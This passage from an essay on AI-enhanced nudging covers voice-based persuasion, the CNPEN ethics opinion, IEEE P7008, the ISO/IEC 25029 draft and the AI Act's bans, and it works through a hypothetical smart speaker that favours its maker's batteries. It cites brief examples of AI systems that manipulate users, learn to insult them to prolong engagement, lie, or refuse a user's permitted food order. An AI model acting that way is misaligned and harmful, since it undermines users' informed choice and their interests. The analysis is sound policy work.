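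Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to these models, yet there is no evidence that the models persuade people in the real world. This is a fair point about elections, where many people are looking for such effects. It is a weaker objection to Devillers's claim, because influence that its targets don't notice is also hard for outsiders to find.

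### Voice compared with text

Almost all of this evidence comes from typed conversations, but Devillers's argument is about speech. A speaking machine loses the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud at an ordinary speaking rate, and few people would listen to the end.

Speech might make up for this in other ways. Pilli and Nallur describe an experiment by Dubiel and colleagues in which higher-quality synthetic voices influenced people's decisions and earned more trust. This supports Devillers's view that a voice has an effect apart from the words. But the experiment compared better voices with worse ones, so it doesn't show that speech is more influential than writing. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on political messages in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and another study in which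 sympathetic listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

Devillers's team compared a robot, a smart speaker and a human, all of which spoke. To test her claim, researchers would need to have the same agent deliver the same script to two groups, aloud to one and in writing to the other. Ideally they would use choices that people make quickly, since she expects speech to work by hurrying them.

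### Purchases, children and lonely users

The result on political views may well not apply to everything else a machine might influence. Many people already have an opinion on economic policy, which a covert persuader has to change. Someone ordering a pizza may have no preference about which restaurant makes it, so the machine can influence the choice without changing a belief, and it has a new opportunity to do so with every order.

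*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) bears more directly on the pizza case than debates about tax do. The researchers had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a conversational agent, while secretly promoting a fifth of the products. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the work as evidence that AI can persuade people to make purchases.

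Children know less than the adults in these experiments, so they are less able to question what a machine tells them. Tisseron told La Tribune that children begin to understand other minds only at around four and a half, and he thought smart speakers unsuitable before age six. Devillers agreed. Her team's marble experiment suggests that machines can sway somewhat older children in one short conversation, but it did not test the effect of a machine that a child talks to every day.

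A lonely person may return to the same companion app daily. If the operator wants people to keep talking, the app has a chance to persuade them to stay each time they say goodbye. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants were talking to strangers, and that persuasion may work differently within an existing relationship. They were referring to people the listener already trusts, but the same caution applies to a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year.

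### Nudges that serve the user

Devillers does not want to ban machines that influence people. She told DirectIndustry e-magazine that there will be too few working people to look after an ageing population, and that robots could help monitor people at the end of their lives as long as they complement human carers rather than replace them. She has also written that a robot's ability to adapt to its owner could help someone manage a drug addiction, and that a company could use the same ability to sell things.

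In *Robotic Nudges*, the philosopher Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ron Arkin go further and ask whether designers may build companion robots that nudge their owners into treating other people better. In one of their examples, a robot taps a parent on the shoulder because a child has been watching television alone for a long time. The parent might be grateful, or might feel accused of bad parenting. This nudge is harder to justify than a reminder to take medicine, because it is mainly for someone else's benefit.

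They take two objections seriously. Deliberately manipulating people may fail to respect them even when the motive is kind, and a technique that works for good purposes will also work for bad ones. But they point out that an owner could decide which nudges a robot may use, which is more control than anyone has over a human friend. A robot that nudges with permission might even increase its owner's freedom.

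Calboli and Engelen (2025) argue in *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy* that personalisation through AI could also make government nudges more respectful by helping people reach their own goals. A system could learn what each person wants and which kinds of nudge that person responds to. Calboli and Engelen expect this to work less well for governments than for companies, and governments' mistakes to have more serious consequences.

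Knowledge of a person's goals, rather than their weaknesses, makes a nudge respectful. A system that knows someone wants to save more money can help them do it. Devillers worries about systems knowing people's weaknesses, such as giving in to flattery, because that knowledge is as useful to a casino as to a pension scheme.

The kind of permission Borenstein and Arkin describe is the best answer to her objection about consent, but it covers only the nudges the owner knows about. Someone who asks a robot to nag them about their pills has not also agreed to let it favour one pharmacy when the prescription runs out.

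## The safeguards she proposes and the standards written for them

Devillers's own proposals from 2020 are brief. Her interviews and her team's work point towards audits of smart speakers, an age limit for them, public education, and robots that complement human carers.

These proposals don't specify who would do the auditing or what a company would have to tell its customers. The detailed answers come from committees, some of which Devillers helped to lead, so the wording may not be hers.

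### The French committee's opinion

*Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021) is an opinion from CNPEN, a digital ethics committee that the French prime minister set up in 2019 under CCNE. Devillers and Alexei Grinbaum were co-rapporteurs of its seven-member working group, and the committee members present adopted the text unanimously. Devillers was therefore willing to endorse the opinion, though she might have written something different alone.

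The committee made 13 recommendations and set out 10 design principles. These bear most directly on nudging:

- A manufacturer that designs an agent to influence behaviour must tell users so and obtain their consent, which they can withdraw at any time.
- Manufacturers must try to rule out malicious manipulation by technical means, and users must be able to flag unwanted remarks.
- Public authorities must assess and regulate talking toys that could influence children.
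- Manufacturers must seek to respect the autonomy of vulnerable users, and must design medical chatbots so that patients do not trust them too much.
- Developers must make sure that an agent states its purpose clearly, for example at the start or end of each conversation.
- Developers should make an agent's architecture, data and dialogue strategies available for audits and legal proceedings.
- Developers should use emotion detection and artificial empathy only in proportion to the agent's purpose.

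CNPEN objected to manipulation even when the result is useful, but it did not condemn nudging as such. It asked whose goal a nudge serves. In one of its examples, a chatbot refuses to order a fast-food meal because the user has not exercised enough. The chatbot could falsely claim that the restaurant has run out of supplies or explain the medical reasons. The explanation is more honest, but refusing the order is not a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, because it takes away an option.

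The consent rule applies when influence is part of an agent's intended use, so it covers a fitness coach but may not cover a habit that a chatbot picks up in training. The committee warned that a chatbot trained to keep people talking might learn to insult users because they tend to answer insults. It explicitly asked manufacturers to study unintended effects only in its recommendation on workplaces, although a general design principle calls for developers to analyse any technical choice that may raise an ethical problem.

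### Nine years of IEEE P7008

Devillers had started work on a standard four years before that opinion. IEEE approved the P7008 project in June 2017, with Devillers as chair and about 30 expected participants. It planned a first ballot for December 2018 and completion in August 2019. In 2021, members of the working group described the standard as nearing completion. IEEE's official project page, *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, still listed it as unfinished in August 2026, with Sean Dougherty as chair.

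Other groups in the same series have finished their standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists nine IEEE ethics standards numbered between 7000 and 7014. One of them, from 2024, covers machines that imitate empathy, which is close to Devillers's field. The breadth of the 2017 definition of a nudge may have slowed P7008.

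The scope has changed a good deal since 2017, when the plan was for a catalogue of typical nudges, both existing and possible, with the concepts and functions needed to design them ethically. The current scope is a set of processes that an organisation would follow to design, monitor and evaluate a system that influences people. The organisation would also have to produce specific documents as evidence that it had taken adequate steps to prevent harm. An undated call for new members, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Wanted*, promised both a catalogue and a design method, so the change seems to have been gradual.

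Processes will probably stay useful longer than catalogues of prohibited nudges. A language model can produce a wording that no catalogue anticipated, and a company that monitors the effects of its product's wording could still catch it. But a consumer group could check a product against a catalogue without the company's help, whereas with a process the company does most of the judging and outsiders review its paperwork.

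The current scope is also narrower. IEEE now describes systems that "adaptively influence behavior by subtle means". That wording may exclude suggestions made openly and robots that affect only their owners' emotions. It would also exclude robots that read a fixed script, like the ones in Devillers's experiments, because they do not adapt.

One of the working group's examples from 2021 was a set of nudges to reduce gender stereotypes in language. A smartphone would offer gender-neutral nouns as the default when completing a word, and users could choose another noun. A robot that talks with students would steer the conversation towards careers that people of the student's gender do not usually choose. The group saw two difficulties. The nudges might obstruct free expression, and the system would have to recognise when a neutral noun was wrong in context. The group's principles called for explicit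 consent, and for users to know that the system would nudge them.

The phone is easier to defend than the robot because its user sees the suggested word and can type a different one. A student talking to the robot hears about engineering but not nursing, and cannot tell whether that was chance, a response to something they said or the designers' policy. If the student agreed beforehand to hear about less usual careers, that satisfies the consent principle, but the student still cannot recognize the nudge when it comes. The robot's good purpose does not make the nudge easier to recognize, and a college that wanted to fill its engineering courses could use the same robot.

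### From a European proposal to an ISO draft

The second route began in JTC 21, the joint committee on AI of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Devillers led its ad hoc group on AI-enhanced nudging, the standards bodies' term for digital nudges that an AI system strengthens. BSI, the British standards body, published the committee's proposal for comment in *AI-enhanced Nudging*. According to the proposal, such nudges are so subtle and widespread that regulators struggle to enforce existing EU rules on personal data and unfair commercial practices.

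The committee proposed that companies assess the risks themselves and build in warnings for users before release, then monitor the system afterwards. The standard would also supply methods for third-party audits. It would not apply to nudges that a designer fixes in an ordinary interface, because it is clear who is responsible for those.

Genorma's *AI-enhanced nudging*, a standards catalogue entry, records that the European project was deleted on 24 October 2022 but gives no reason. The work continued as ISO/IEC 25029, which Filip (2024), in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, describes as a joint development, led by ISO, of a project that started in JTC 21. David Filip convenes the working group on trustworthy AI in the joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. The two bodies approved the new project in April 2024, and by October the working group was asking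 for 36 months instead of 18.

The ISO text is not Devillers's own. Filip names Enrico Panai, an AI ethicist, as its editor and does not mention her.

In October 2024 the working group also cut "processes for self-assessment or/and third-party audits" from the project's scope. Filip explains the cut by neutrality about conformity assessment, the principle that a standard should leave open whether the company, its customer or an independent body checks compliance. This is a normal rule for ISO standards, so the cut does not suggest that anyone wanted to weaken this one. It does mean that a company could follow the standard without ever having an outside audit.

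National bodies voted on a committee draft until 31 October 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging*, a record from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). ETUC reported in December that they had approved it with comments. This is the latest vote with a reported result. The next version, a draft international standard, went to public enquiry in June 2026. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute (DIN), gave 7 September as the closing date. JTC 21 is processing an identical European version in parallel, so the project has in effect returned to the committee where it began.

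The draft's table of contents, in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), outlines the method. A company describes its system and goals, looks for nudges, examines how the system presents choices and identifies risks from the viewpoint of several disciplines. It then assesses the ethical risk against a "threshold of ethical neutrality" and makes a declaration. Monitoring and mitigation follow. The illustrated use cases include subscriptions, charity donations, product suggestions, prices that depend on the customer's device and account deletion. Their captions describe pop-ups, lists and sign-up screens, but none mentions speech, which worries Devillers most.

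### What the AI Act bans

European law already prohibits the worst cases. Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second ban, also limited to significant harm, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The 2021 draft that CNPEN described covered only physical or psychological harm, whereas the preamble to the final Act also mentions financial interests. The company need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines also list "harmful manipulation, and deception"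 among the prohibited practices, as ETUC reports. The Act does not ban nudges that leave people able to make an informed decision or that do each person little harm, and the preamble states that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The Act's separate ban on emotion recognition applies to workplaces and schools, so it does not stop a company from using a smart speaker to detect anxiety in a customer's voice at home.

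### A speaker that favours its maker's products

Suppose a company makes both a smart speaker and its own brand of batteries. When a customer asks for batteries, the speaker offers the company's brand first, and it learns from past orders which wording sells the most. A pack costs €1 more than an equally good rival. If the nudge changes 10% of five million orders a year, customers together pay €500,000 more than they needed to. No individual loses more than a few euros, so the AI Act's ban almost certainly does not apply. (These figures are invented.)

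Under CNPEN's recommendations, the company would have to tell customers that the speaker is designed to influence what they buy, and obtain their consent. It could do both once, in the terms people accept when they set up the speaker, but few would remember this when the batteries ran out months later. A more useful notice would come with the offer: "This is our own brand, and there is a cheaper one." That takes about three seconds to say, but the company would lose most of its advantage, so it would be unlikely to choose such a notice voluntarily.

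To assess the risk, the company would first have to recognise the ordering as a nudge. Two of the ISO draft's use cases cover product suggestions, which makes this hard to overlook. The assessors would then ask how much more the customer pays, how easily the customer can hear the alternatives, and whether the household includes a child or someone with dementia. They might reasonably conclude that the design poses a low risk for batteries but a much higher one for medicines or loans.

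If an employee had written a rule to name the company's brand first, the customer would hear the same words and pay the same price. But the company could argue that AI does not enhance the nudge, because the European proposal excluded nudges fixed in deterministic systems.

Monitoring matters because the speaker keeps learning. It may stop mentioning rivals if that sells more of the company's batteries. Complaints will not reveal this, since customers do not know what they have missed. The company could test for it by having the speaker name a rival first in a small, random share of orders. If 60% of customers buy the company's brand when they hear it first and 35% when they hear it third, hearing it first rather than third raises its share by 25 percentage points. The company could repeat the test every month and look separately at older customers or people who order late at night.

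An auditor would need the results of those tests, the speaker's training goal and records of what it said. CNPEN acknowledged that keeping conversations for this purpose conflicts with protecting personal data. Auditors could avoid part of that conflict by placing their own orders from test accounts with different histories. They would still need the company's cooperation to find out why the speaker favoured one brand, and neither the ISO draft's scope nor P7008's current one guarantees that cooperation.

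### Objections

A disclosed nudge may work as well as a hidden one. CNPEN itself observed that some users become emotionally involved with an agent even though they know it is a machine, and concluded that informing them "cannot be sufficient to dissolve all the effects". The persuasion experiments by Tomaino and by Velez and colleagues suggest the same.

These experiments concern opinions, so they don't directly test a notice that a smart speaker favours its maker's batteries. In a simple direct test, every customer would hear the company's brand first. One group would get no notice, another a notice at set-up, and a third a notice with each order. If all three groups bought the brand equally often, disclosure would not have weakened the nudge.

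Even with that result, disclosure would still be useful, because customers who know about the favouritism can switch it off or buy another speaker, and some will knowingly accept it because it saves time. In its public consultation, CNPEN used an example much like Devillers's pizza order and asked whether explaining the chatbot's criteria would solve the problem. An explanation would help customers who have time to listen, but changing the order in which the chatbot names the restaurants would be more effective for everyone else.

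Another criticism of the process standards is that they require documentation but don't limit how much a machine may influence people. A company could identify the battery nudge, measure its effect at 25 points, file the result and keep using it. The documents would still have some value because they would show a court or regulator that the company knew about the effect, and would make named people responsible for a nudge that no employee wrote.

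The ISO draft's neutrality threshold could work more like a cap, depending on how precisely the final text defines it. A threshold of "no significant ethical impact" would let a company decide for itself that it complies. A rule requiring a smart speaker to mention the cheapest equivalent product would be much harder to evade. The companies with the most at stake may also help write the rules. ETUC cites a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which argues that big technology firms are setting their own AI standards.

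Finally, companies can ignore a technical standard unless a law or contract requires it, and those that profit most from bad nudges have the least reason to adopt one. A hospital could, for example, require compliance when it buys care robots. Under the AI Act, companies that follow a harmonised standard, one the Commission has accepted for the purpose, are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. But as ETUC described it in early 2025, the preliminary list of six documents that JTC 21 sent to the Commission covered subjects such as risk management, bias and cybersecurity, and did not include nudging.
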